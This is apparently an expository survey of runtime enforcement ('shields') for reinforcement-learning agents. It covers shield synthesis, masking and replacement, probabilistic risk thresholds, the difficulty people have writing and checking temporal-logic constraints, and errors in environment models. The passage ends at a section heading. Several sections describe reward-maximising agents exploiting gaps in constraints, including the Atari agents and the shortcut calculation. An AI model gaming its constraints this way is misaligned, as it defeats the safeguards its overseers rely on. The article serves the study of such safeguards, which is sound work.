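# Open challenges in runtime enforcement for learning agents: wrong constraints, altered learning and the correctness of the enforcer

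## How an enforcer is joined to a learning agent

Runtime enforcement is a way of keeping a system within stated limits while it runs. A separate component, the enforcer, checks each action the system proposes and blocks or replaces any that would break a constraint. Researchers have built enforcers for chips, programs and robots. Agents that learn by trial and error need them because nobody can verify in advance how an agent will behave when it is still learning. Three problems remain open while the agent is learning. The constraint, or the model of the world behind it, may be wrong. The interventions may change what the agent learns. Somebody also has to show that the enforcer itself works as its designers claim.

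The best-studied enforcers for learning agents are shields. A program computes a shield from a specification, which is a formal statement of which behaviour is permitted, and an environment model, which describes what can happen after each action. The idea comes from hardware. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed it for chip designs too complex to verify and for bought-in components whose source code the buyer cannot inspect. The design is left unchanged, and a small circuit attached to it corrects its outputs only when necessary and as little as possible. One example in the paper is a traffic-light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The controller may take account of car sensors, pedestrian buttons and the weather, but its shield needs only three rules: the two roads never have a green light at the same time, both lights are red when an emergency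 vehicle approaches, and green never switches from one road to the other without an all-red phase in between.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017; presented at AAAI 2018) applied the idea to learning agents. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) extended it to environments where some risk is unavoidable. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the field and listed what it still lacked, including ways to obtain models of large systems, safety analysis for agents that observe only part of their environment, and common benchmarks.

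### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the results of its own actions. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses a delivery drone as an example. The states are cells of a map, the actions are moves north, east, south or west, and wind makes the outcome of a move uncertain.

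The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions: it assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. The agent tries to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the discounted sum of rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At the start the agent knows neither the transition probabilities nor the rewards. Many algorithms therefore keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows action a in state s, and correct it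 after every step. Q-learning, one of the oldest, does so by the rule

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

where α is the learning rate and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. Deep reinforcement learning puts a neural network in place of the table of estimates. Algorithms that work from experience alone, as Q-learning does, are "model-free"; "model-based" ones build an estimate of the MDP and plan with it.

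A learning agent has to explore, which means taking actions whose results it does not yet know. If it always took the action it currently estimates to be best, it would never find out whether another was better. A common method is to act at random with a small probability ε. Jansen and colleagues set ε to 0.05 when they trained an agent on the arcade game PAC-MAN, so about one decision in twenty was random.

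Enforcement has to begin during training because the agent explores. A designer can attach a penalty to crashes, but the agent only learns from the penalty after it has crashed, usually many times. In a simulator those crashes use up some computing time, but on a machine working near people they may injure someone. The crashes also don't reliably stop as the agent improves. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to cross a grid with slippery tiles next to lava, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for sliding into the lava. The agent without a shield ended up with a reasonable reward but kept sliding into the lava throughout training. This is to be expected of an agent that maximises its average reward, since its gains can outweigh a rare disaster.

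### Why waiting for the violation is too late

Much of the earlier work on runtime enforcement dealt with programs, and its enforcers acted on the trace, the record of what the program had done so far. Bloem and colleagues describe three such designs. One halts the program when it is about to break a rule, another suppresses or inserts actions, and a third buffers actions until the execution has proved safe. None of these suits a system that must respond at once, such as a car on the motorway.

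Physical systems also have momentum, or something like it, and the survey by Könighofer and colleagues gives this as the main reason why trace-based enforcement may fail for learning agents. When the trace starts to violate the specification, no good action may be left. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before anyone could detect a fall. Their other example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. With the inlet valve open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second, while between 0 and 1 litre flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep any new setting for at least three seconds, and the tank must neither overflow nor run dry. The shield for this tank forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds at full inflow and no outflow could add six litres. Opening it at 95 litres breaks no rule at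 that moment, but the valve then has to stay open, and whether the tank overflows depends on how much water people use.

An enforcer for such systems must therefore detect the last state from which a violation can still be avoided and act there.

### Masking and replacement

There are two places in the loop between agent and environment where an enforcer can sit.

Under masking, also called pre-shielding or preemptive shielding, the enforcer acts before the agent chooses an action. It reads the current state, works out which actions are permitted there, and passes the list to the agent. The agent picks one, the environment executes it, and the agent receives the new state and reward as usual.

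Under replacement, or post-shielding, the agent first chooses from the full set of actions. The enforcer lets the chosen action through if it is permitted and otherwise substitutes a permitted one. The environment then responds to the executed action. The designer has to decide how the substitute is chosen. Pranger and Könighofer mention a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action available, or the permitted action that the agent rates highest. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranking of actions, and the shield executes the first safe one.

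Masking requires a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Several popular algorithms, including proximal policy optimisation and deep Q-learning, have versions that do. Replacement works with any learning algorithm, and even with a policy that no longer learns. However, the executed action can differ from the proposed one, so the designer must decide which of the two to credit with the reward, and this choice affects what the agent learns.

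### How a program computes a shield

The computation starts with the specification. Shields usually enforce safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. What sets these properties apart is that every violation shows up after finitely many steps: there is a moment at which the rule is broken and nothing later can mend it. Engineers often write them in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("at every step from now on") and X ("at the next step") to ordinary logic. Half of the tank's valve rule reads

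G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)),

or in words: whenever the valve is open and closes at the next step, it stays closed for two steps more. A program translates such a formula into an automaton, a finite machine that reads states and actions one at a time and enters an error state once they break the rule. The automaton's own state does the remembering. It records, for example, how long the valve has been shut, so that a rule about sequences turns into a rule about which states to avoid.

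The second ingredient is the environment model. For an absolute guarantee, the model needs only to list what can happen after each action, without probabilities. It can be coarse as long as it is conservative, meaning that it allows everything the real environment can do. It can also leave out anything that doesn't affect safety, which is often most of the problem. For one PAC-MAN maze, Jansen and colleagues put the full MDP at about 10⁵⁰ states and the part that matters for safety at about 10¹², because the shield doesn't need to track which dots the player has eaten.

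The program then combines the automaton and the model into a two-player game. The agent picks actions, and the environment responds with any outcome the model allows. The computation treats the environment as an opponent trying to force a violation. For the water tank, the game has 602 states.

To solve the game, the program works backwards from the unsafe states:

- D₀ is the set of unsafe states.
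- Dₖ₊₁ is Dₖ together with every state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment has some response that leads into Dₖ.
- The program stops when a round adds nothing new, that is, when Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ.

This stopping point is the fixpoint, and the program always reaches it if there are finitely many states. The states outside the final set form the safe set, or winning region. From any state in the safe set, the agent can avoid a violation forever, whatever the modelled environment does. In each safe state, the shield permits exactly the actions whose possible outcomes are all in the safe set.

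Every safe state has at least one permitted action, since otherwise the program would have added that state to the dangerous ones. Permitted actions lead only to safe states. So an agent that starts in a safe state and takes only permitted actions will stay in safe states and always have a permitted action available.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield is as permissive as it can be. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, that action leads to a violation with positive probability no matter how the agent behaves afterwards. An enforcer that allowed the action could guarantee safety only by assuming that the real environment is a different one.

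Computation limits the size of the environments these methods can handle. Könighofer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the best methods handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may require far more. Pranger and Könighofer write that their own tool, Tempest, is confined to small state spaces because it stores every state explicitly, and that its users must still build the model.

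Control engineers have their own enforcers, called safety filters, for systems whose states are continuous, such as the position and speed of a vehicle. These filters use the same principle of finding a set in which the system can always remain and overriding any command that would take the system out of it. The exact computation does not carry over, however, because according to the survey, no general algorithm can compute the most permissive enforcer for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches. Designers therefore simplify the dynamics or accept a filter that also blocks some safe actions.

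### A row of six cells

A small example shows all the parts. Six cells, numbered 0 to 5, lie in a row, and cell 5 is unsafe. At each step the agent moves one cell left, stays, or moves one cell right; moving left from cell 0 leaves it in cell 0. Wind may then push it one cell to the right. The specification is "never be in cell 5". The table lists where the agent can end up after each action, without and with wind.

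| Cell | Left | Stay | Right | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 or 2 | left, stay, right |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 | left, stay, right |
| 2 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 | left, stay, right |
| 3 | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 | left, stay |
| 4 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 | 5 | left |

The backward computation starts with D₀ = {5}. Only cell 4, next to the edge, could be added in the first round. Staying or moving right there can end in cell 5, but moving left ends in cell 3 or 4 even if the wind blows, so cell 4 is not added to the dangerous states. No other cell is added either, and the computation stops with cells 0 to 4 as the safe set. The shield therefore permits every action in cells 0 to 2, left or stay in cell 3, and only left in cell 4, as the last column shows.

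Suppose the agent is in cell 3 and would go right if unconstrained. Under masking, it can choose only left or stay. Under replacement, it proposes right, and the shield executes left or stay instead, depending on the rule for substitutes. In cell 4, a replacing shield executes left whatever the agent proposes.

If the wind is stronger and a gust can carry the agent two cells, moving left from cell 4 may end in cell 5, so cell 4 is dangerous. Cell 3 is then dangerous too, because moving left from there may end in cell 4. Working backward in the same way shows that cells 2, 1 and 0 are also dangerous, so the safe set is empty. No shield exists for this problem, and the designer can only weaken the safety requirement.

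### Accepting some risk

One way of asking for less is to tolerate violations that are improbable enough. A probabilistic shield works with the transition probabilities of the MDP and needs two further numbers, a horizon h and a risk threshold. In the notation of Pranger and Könighofer, slightly simplified, the risk of action a in state s is

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′, h − 1),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and m(s′, h − 1) is the lowest probability of a violation within the remaining h − 1 steps that any policy can achieve from s′. The shield permits an action if its risk does not exceed the threshold. If every action in a state exceeds it, the shield falls back on the least risky one.

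If the one-cell wind in the row blows with probability 0.1, staying in cell 4 has a risk of 0.1. Moving right from cell 3 has the same risk, since the agent can retreat to the left afterwards at no risk. Moving right from cell 4 has a risk of 1, and every other action has a risk of 0. A threshold of 0.05 reproduces the table above, and a threshold of 0.1 adds "stay" in cell 4 and "right" in cell 3.

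Jansen and colleagues used a relative threshold instead. Their shield permits an action if δ times its risk is no greater than the risk of the safest action in the same state. It permits only the safest actions at δ = 1 and every action at δ = 0. A relative threshold suits states in which every action is risky. It makes no difference in the row of cells, because each safe cell has an action with zero risk, so no positive δ permits a risky one.

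The horizon is finite because failure is all but certain over unlimited time if every step carries some chance of it. A threshold on the eventual probability would then block nearly everything. Jansen and colleagues also limited the horizon because they had learned their model from data, and its errors accumulate the further ahead one computes. But a short horizon misses dangers that develop slowly. Their PAC-MAN shield computed risk ten steps ahead. In a small maze with one ghost, it raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts the share rose only from 1% to 7%, and with four it stayed at zero, because the ghosts could encircle the player over more steps than the shield computed.

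The formula also assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible after the current step. A learner need not do this, so the threshold does not cap the total risk of a run. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) aim to close this gap in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*.

### The form of the guarantee

Under four conditions, a shield without a risk threshold guarantees that an agent that starts in the safe set never violates the specification, no matter how badly it has learned so far.

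1. The specification is right. The shield in the row of cells protects against cell 5 and nothing else. If cell 4 is harmful too and nobody wrote that down, the agent is free to drift into it.

2. The environment model is right. A shield built for one-cell gusts permits staying in cell 3, from where a two-cell gust carries the agent into cell 5. Alshiekh and colleagues write this condition into the game itself: if the environment does something that the model excludes, the play counts as won for the agent's side, and the proof covers nothing that happens afterwards. The condition extends to the shield's inputs, since a shield can keep a drone out of every state marked "collision" but, as Könighofer and colleagues point out in their 2025 article, cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

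3. The enforcer is built correctly. Bloem and colleagues saw an advantage here, because certifying a small shield, or the program that computes it, is easier than certifying the complex design behind it. It still takes work. Until 2026 Tempest had no algorithm for games with several players whose risk values were provably correct, and in most applications a user still writes by hand the function that maps the agent's observations to states of the model.

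4. The enforcer is always on. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that a policy trained with replacement may still propose unsafe actions when training ends, whether or not the designer penalised them, so the shield has to stay in place for as long as the agent acts. An agent whose every proposal in cell 4 turned into a move to the left, with the same reward each time, has had no occasion to learn that moving right from there ends in cell 5.

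## Errors in the written constraint

A shield enforces whatever formula its designer supplies, and every proof about the shield takes that formula as given, so the proofs cannot reveal that the formula is wrong. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, trace their interest in this problem to a research talk on robot planning that two of them attended. The speaker opened with a short introduction to linear temporal logic that contained a mistake. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed it, although the audience knew something of the logic.

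The first tests usually reveal errors in the constraint that keep the agent from doing its task, but errors that allow harm may go unnoticed until the agent causes it. Learning agents are unusually good at finding errors of this second kind.

### Six kinds of error

The simplest error is to leave a hazard out of the constraint. For example, none of the three rules in Bloem and colleagues' traffic-light shield mentions pedestrians. If a learning controller gave the highway a green light while somebody was still on the crossing, the shield would not intervene, because the controller would have broken no rule.

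A rule can also forbid too much. In a 2025 article, Könighofer and colleagues measured the effect on a simulated delivery drone that has to get past some buildings while wind pushes it off course with a probability of 5% in each cell. They trained the drone with shields that computed risk 20 steps ahead and tolerated a collision risk of 0, 0.03 or 0.05. The zero-risk shield kept the drone out of the gap between the buildings, so it learned to fly all the way around them and ended with a lower reward. The other two shields allowed it through the gap, and with either one it learned faster and earned more reward than with the zero-risk shield or no shield. A designer who tried only the zero-risk shield would have seen the drone deliver its packages safely and would have had no reason to suspect that the rule was too strict.

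Sometimes the formula means something other than what its author had in mind. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, built an automated tutor for people who make such mistakes. To follow one of their examples, the reader needs two more operators. F means "at some step, now or later", and a U b ("a until b") means that b holds at some step and a holds at every step before it. The sentence to translate is "the blue light turns on exactly once". The correct formula in Prasad and colleagues' example is

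¬blue U (blue ∧ X G ¬blue),

or in words: the light stays off until a step at which it is on, and from the next step it is off for good. The tempting wrong answer is shorter:

F(blue ∧ X G ¬blue).

This formula requires the light to be on at some step and off at every later step. A light that flashes forty times and then stays off also satisfies it, because no flash follows the fortieth. If "blue" stands for a pump releasing a dose of a drug, the formula allows forty doses where one was intended.

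Other rules hold trivially, because "if p then q" is true whenever p is false. Verification engineers call this vacuous satisfaction. Suppose a rule applies when an emergency vehicle approaches, but the programmer ties that condition to an unconnected sensor. The condition never becomes true, so every run satisfies the rule and the shield never acts on it. The log shows no violations, just as it would if the rule worked.

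Some rules are impossible for any strategy to satisfy. The formula may contradict itself, or nearly so. In their surveys, Greenman and colleagues often met G(red) U (¬red), presumably meant to express that the red light stays on until it goes off. The left-hand part requires red to stay on forever, so no run that begins with red on can satisfy the whole formula. They call the formula unsatisfiable, but a run that begins with red off does satisfy it, because the left-hand part then doesn't have to hold at any step. A rule without a contradiction can still be "unrealizable", meaning that the environment can force a violation, as the two-cell gusts could in the row of six cells. This kind of error is the least dangerous, since the computation fails before the agent has taken a step. But the designer then has to weaken the requirement to get any shield at all, and may weaken the wrong part.

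The last error is to write a constraint that forbids harm but doesn't require progress, so an agent can satisfy it without doing its task. In the row of cells, the agent can avoid cell 5 by moving left forever, and a drone can avoid hitting buildings by never taking off.

### Rules that let the agent stall

Designers usually rely on the reward to encourage progress. Könighofer and colleagues, for instance, give their drone a small penalty for every step. This encourages the agent to finish but doesn't guarantee that it will. To guarantee progress, the designer has to include it in the specification, which poses a fundamental problem for the method in the previous section.

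"The drone eventually reaches its destination" is a liveness property. No finite record can prove that the drone has violated it, because the drone may still arrive later. So there is never a moment when a shield must intervene to prevent a violation.

One solution is to add a deadline. "The drone reaches its destination within 30 minutes" is a safety property, because after 30 minutes it is clear whether the drone has met it. However, a shield exists only if the agent can meet the deadline under every behaviour the model allows, which is impossible if the modelled wind can hold the drone back indefinitely.

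Könighofer and colleagues describe a weaker remedy, in which the shield only keeps the goal within reach. It might stop the drone from draining its battery so far that it could no longer reach the goal. Ensuring that the drone does reach it requires a further assumption, for example that the drone acts at random with a small probability and so will eventually get there. Many agents satisfy this assumption during training, but no longer do once the designer switches off random exploration for deployment.

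Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, enforce liveness directly. Many learned policies assign a probability to each action, and the enforcer shifts these probabilities towards actions that make progress. A parameter sets the strength of the shift, and an operator can raise it while the system runs, for example when a robot urgently needs to recharge. They prove that a weak enough setting keeps the expected reward arbitrarily close to that of the unshielded policy, provided the agent can get from any state in the winning region to any other. The enforcer needs to know which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. However, they designed it for policies that have finished learning. An agent still in training would be learning from the results of action probabilities that the enforcer keeps changing.

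### How well people read and write temporal logic

Someone has to write the formula, and someone else should check it. Only a few experiments have measured how well people do either.

Greenman and colleagues surveyed four groups over two years. The first, 90 students in a university course on applied logic, mostly helped to generate questions and a list of typical mistakes. The other three groups answered a selection of these questions: 57 students from the following year's course, 29 researchers who had seen the logic before, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud as they worked. Twenty-two of the researchers worked at least partly in formal methods or verification. The questions were about simple things, such as a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. The tasks included translating a formula into English and an English sentence into a formula.

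| Group | Wrong answers, formula to English | Wrong answers, English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

Writing formulas is therefore harder than reading them, and producing a specification requires writing them. The figure for researchers is rough because each wrote only two formulas, 58 in all. Greenman and colleagues also asked the students to check only the syntax of their formulas, whereas an engineer at work could test what a formula means. Ambiguous English also caused some of the errors. Eighteen student answers were correct for a reasonable but unintended reading. For example, "Blue will turn on" may mean that blue is on now or later, or that it changes from off to on. An engineer who works from a written safety requirement faces the same ambiguity.

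The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out a G. In every group, every question had at least one answer with this mistake. Suppose the designer of the shield for the row of cells writes ¬cell5 instead of G ¬cell5. A formula without a temporal operator applies only to the first step, so the automaton built from it checks only where the agent starts. The shield then permits every action in every cell, including a move to the right from cell 4. Leaving out a G inside a formula has a subtler effect. G(alarm → G still) keeps a robot arm still for ever once an alarm has sounded, whereas G(alarm → still) lets the arm move again as soon as the alarm stops.

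A later study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, added five sets of survey data, some of it on a version of the logic for runs that end. The study again found mistakes among experts.

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people could tell if a rule excludes every bad outcome, which is closer to what a safety reviewer must judge. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a relative of the logic above for measured quantities. It attaches time intervals to the operators and compares signals with numbers, so G[0,10](speed < 5) means that the speed stays below 5 for the next ten time units. The 62 participants saw a small grid on which a blue team and sometimes a red team played capture the flag. Given a starting position and a specification for blue's plans, they chose one of three answers: the specification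 was valid, meaning that every plan satisfying it won the game; it was invalid because no plan satisfied it; or it was invalid because some plan satisfied it and still let blue lose. Each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from 60, after practice questions with feedback, and earned money for correct answers.

Participants got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would give 33%, but half of the 60 specifications were valid, so a participant who always answered "valid" would have averaged 50%.

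The direction of the errors matters more than the average. People judged valid specifications correctly more often than not, but were wrong more often than right when a specification allowed blue to lose. Both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. That is the wrong habit for checking an enforcer, because the checker needs to know whether any permitted behaviour does harm.

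Scores correlated modestly (0.28) with self-reported familiarity with formal methods, but the 13 participants who called themselves familiar were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Showing the same specifications as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees made no measurable difference to scores, although participants preferred the text.

Siu and colleagues rightly decline to extend these numbers to real robot operators, since all the participants were new to the task and little was at stake. The experiment still counts against the common claim that formal specifications are safe to rely on because people can read them. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made a claim of this kind, and none had tested it on people other than its authors.

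A better notation might help. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) splits a long formula into a hierarchy of short ones, and participants in its user study read the hierarchical version faster and more accurately. But the analysis excluded responses with low accuracy on the objective questions, treating them as a sign that the respondents did not understand temporal logic. This removed some of the readers a clearer notation should help. Siu and colleagues suggest changing the reviewer's task instead, by asking which of several specifications is valid or by showing example runs next to the formula, but they had not tested either idea.

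### What a learner does with a gap

An omission that hardly matters for an ordinary program can matter a great deal for a reward-maximising agent. A calculation with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose an agent can choose among 1,000 courses of action in each episode. A hundred of them are harmful shortcuts, and each earns more reward than any harmless course. The designer finds 99 of the shortcuts and writes rules against them, leaving 901 courses.

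Without the rules, an agent that chooses at random would take a shortcut in 10% of episodes. With them, it takes the one remaining shortcut in 1 of 901 episodes, or about 0.11%, so the rules prevent nearly 99% of the harm.

An agent that repeats the best course it has found so far and explores at random in 5% of episodes finds the remaining shortcut with probability 0.05/901 per episode, so on average after about 18,000 episodes. Once it has credited the shortcut with its reward, it takes the shortcut in at least 95% of later episodes. Without any rules, it would have found its first shortcut after about 200 episodes. Having 99 of the 100 rules therefore delays the agent's first shortcut by a factor of 90 but has almost no effect on how often it takes shortcuts in the long run.

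The delay may still be useful. A simulator can run 18,000 episodes quickly, but a robot that needs a minute for each would take twelve and a half days of continuous running. Real agents also don't explore evenly. An agent will find the rest of a shortcut much sooner if completing half of it already earns some reward, but it may never find a shortcut that requires a long and exact sequence of moves.

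The calculation also underestimates some rules. It assumes that every shortcut needs its own rule, but "never be in cell 5" blocks every route to cell 5, including routes that nobody has thought of. A designer who can name the bad outcome does not have to foresee the ways of reaching it. The argument applies fully only to outcomes that nobody named and whose harm doesn't reduce the reward. These conditions often occur together, because a person who forgets a hazard in the specification is likely to forget it in the reward too.

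In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) wrote 42 safety properties by hand for 31 games on the Atari 2600 console. Some were general, such as "don't lose lives", and others were specific to one game, such as "duck avoids cars" in Freeway. For each property, they programmed a function that uses the number of lives, the rewards and the screen image to mark a state as safe or unsafe. They then took six agents, trained with some of the best methods available, and enumerated every run that each agent could produce from the game's random starts.

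All six agents violated 24 of the 42 properties. The only four that all six satisfied were ones that an agent acting at random would satisfy more than half the time. Some agents satisfied "don't die", which people find hard, but agents that played well violated many properties that require no foresight, such as staying within bounds. Giacobbe and colleagues had conjectured that satisfying these properties would help an agent score highly. If so, the score alone was not enough to teach the agents to satisfy them.

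Their remedy was a shield that looks a limited number of steps ahead in the emulator and picks the action the agent ranks highest among those that are safe over those steps. With it, every agent satisfied the properties that need no foresight. The study makes a good case for writing down even obvious rules. It cannot show whether 42 properties were enough, because they counted violations only of the properties they had thought of. They also attached the shield only after the agents had finished training, so no agent could learn to exploit gaps in the list.

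### A limit on each step and a limit on the run

A common error in writing constraints for probabilistic shields is to limit the risk of each step when the designer wants to limit the risk of the whole run.

Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a chain of four decisions. At each one, the agent can take action A, which carries no risk, or action B, which leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. The probability of reaching a bad state within the four steps must not exceed 0.1. Any policy that takes B at most once meets this requirement.

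A shield that judges actions singly reasons as follows at the first step. If the agent takes B now and A from then on, the total risk is 0.1, which is within the limit, so B is permitted. At the second step the agent is still unharmed and the same reasoning applies again. The shield permits B four times. An agent that takes it every time reaches a bad state with probability

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.344,

more than three times the limit. Over 20 such steps the figure would be 0.88. If B earns more than A, a reward maximiser will learn to do just that.

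Lowering the threshold for each step does not solve the problem. To keep the combined risk of four equally risky steps below 0.1, the risk of each step would have to stay below about 0.026. That threshold would block B even once, although taking it once was acceptable. Könighofer and colleagues warn that in other environments, blocking on this principle can leave the agent with no permitted action, even where safe policies exist.

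Permissive schedulers take the agent's history into account. A scheduler is a policy, and a permissive one allows several actions at each step, chosen so that the agent stays within the limit for the whole run whichever of them it picks. In the chain, it allows B at the second step only if the agent did not take B at the first, which meets the requirement exactly. But permissive schedulers are hard to compute, and they tend to be conservative because a risk that the agent has taken and survived still counts against it. Könighofer and colleagues settle for the stepwise shield.

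Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, treat the limit on total expected cost over a run as a budget. Their algorithm, ProSh, adds the remaining budget to the state that the agent observes. The agent proposes probabilities for its actions and a share of the budget for each. A second learned component, the backup critic, estimates the lowest expected cost that can follow each action. If the proposal's expected cost exceeds the budget, the shield mixes in the safest known action with just enough probability to bring the expected cost within the budget.

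Suppose a bad state in the chain has a cost of 1 and there is no discounting. If the budget is 0.1 and the agent proposes B, the shield allows it, but this uses up the whole budget, so the shield permits only A afterwards. If the budget is 0.05 and the agent proposes B with certainty, the shield has to halve the expected cost, so it executes B half the time and A half the time.

ProSh needs no model of the environment, which is its great attraction. What it offers in return is a weaker sort of guarantee. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the expected cost is at most

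x₀ + 2Δ / (1 − γ),

where x₀ is the starting budget, Δ the largest error of the backup critic over all states and actions, and γ the discount factor for costs. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 adds 2 to the bound. If the budget is 10, that may be tolerable. If the budget stands for a 10% chance of disaster, the bound says nothing. And the critic is likely to be at its worst early in training, when the agent explores most.

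The bound also applies only to the average cost. In one example, the limit is an expected cost of 0.5, and the best policy chooses each of two actions half the time. This policy meets the limit exactly, but individual runs can exceed it. That is acceptable when the cost is wear on a machine, but a designer may want a stricter limit when the cost is injuries. The proof that ProSh can still find the best policy covers only deterministic environments, in which each action has a single possible result.

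Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their method, ProSh, on six simulated robot tasks, with three runs on each. In two tasks with a speed limit, ProSh stayed within the cost limit throughout training. In two tasks that required circling inside a boundary, it stayed within the cost limit after the first few steps. In the last two, where the robot had to reach a goal among hazards, its average cost was near or below the limit but sometimes rose above it. The researchers count ProSh as unsafe on one of these two tasks, and the only competing method they count as safe on that task earned hardly any reward.

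### Checking constraints and learning them

A program can find some of these errors without knowing what the designer wanted.

Checking whether a strategy exists takes no extra computation, because computing the shield already shows whether the starting state lies in the safe set. Testing first whether the rules contradict each other is useful because, if they do, the designer knows that the fault lies in the rules and not in the environment model. Even this test is difficult for signal temporal logic. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) calls the efficient validation of a set of requirements an important open problem, and offers a method for formulas with bounded time intervals. Neither test can detect a missing rule, because a specification with fewer rules is easier to satisfy and one with no rules always passes.

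Trivial rules need a different test, in which the designer deletes one rule, computes the shield again and compares the permitted actions. If they are the same, the rule does nothing in this model, either because its condition never becomes true or because another rule already covers it. This test would detect the mistake of writing ¬cell5 and forgetting the G, since the shield permits the same actions with or without that rule. It would not detect the error in G(alarm → still), which blocks some actions but fewer than the designer intended. It would also not detect a sensor that works in the model but is unplugged on the robot.

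A person has to check whether a formula means what was intended. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), a project to turn a catalogue of dangerous traffic situations into formulas, used a tool called STL Debugger for this. The user writes a formula, inspects examples of its meaning, often finds that it differs from what they intended, and revises it. The project's users found the tool useful even though they had a background in logic. People can probably judge a formula better from examples than from the formula alone. But they still have to recognise a bad example, and no example can show a hazard for which the formula has no variable.

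Instead of writing the formula by hand, designers can now have a language model translate English rules into temporal logic, but *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* warns that this requires accurate human supervision. The supervisor then has the same task that participants in Siu and colleagues' experiment struggled with.

Another route is to learn the constraint from examples. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes methods that infer formulas, or the numerical thresholds in them, from examples of good behaviour and sometimes bad behaviour. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025) is a survey devoted to mining specifications in linear temporal logic.

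Good examples are difficult to learn from because too many formulas fit them. Suppose an expert demonstrates a task in the row of cells a hundred times and never leaves cells 0 to 2. "Never enter cell 5", "never enter cell 3" and "anything is permitted" all fit the demonstrations. We cannot tell from the data whether the expert avoided cell 3 because it was dangerous or because there was nothing to do there, so the choice of formula depends on the learning method's bias towards strict or simple formulas. A strict formula forbids every solution that the expert did not happen to use, while a lenient one fails to forbid some hazards.

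Bad examples narrow the choice of constraint, but somebody must first have had the accident or imagined it, and anyone who can imagine it could also have written the rule. Explanations may help too, if the expert can say why she kept away from cell 3; *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations* (2024) explores combining them with demonstrations. Demonstrations still cover the situations that competent people get into, whereas a reward maximiser goes wherever the reward is highest. A learned constraint therefore has the least evidence behind it where the agent is most likely to exploit a mistake.

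The agent itself may be the best tool available for finding hazards that nobody has named. A designer can train it in a simulator with the proposed shield in place, look at the behaviour that earns the most reward, add a rule against that behaviour if it is harmful, and repeat. This method finds only harms that the simulator can represent and that a person recognises on seeing them. If a round finds nothing new, the designer still doesn't know whether the list of hazards is complete or the agent needed more training time.

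## Errors in the enforcer's model of the environment

Suppose the designer of the shield for the row of six cells wrote the right constraint but assumed that a gust pushes the agent at most one cell to the right, when some gusts push it two. Her shield permits twelve actions across cells 0 to 4. Three of them can put the agent in cell 5 in one step: moving right from cell 2, staying in cell 3, and moving left from cell 4, which is the only action the shield permits there.

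Correcting the model does not help her, because with two-cell gusts the safe set is empty, as the first section showed. Even if the agent starts in cell 0 and always moves left, four such gusts in a row carry it into cell 5.

The real danger may still be tiny. If two-cell gusts come in one step out of a hundred, independently of each other, four in a row have a probability of 0.01⁴, or one in a hundred million. The computation takes no account of this, because it treats the wind as an opponent. So the designer can have a model too narrow to be safe or one so broad that it permits nothing. A probabilistic shield offers a way between the two, but only if somebody knows how often the gusts come. (Faulty sensors cause similar trouble, since the enforcer then looks up the wrong row of a correct table.)

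### Noticing that the model has failed

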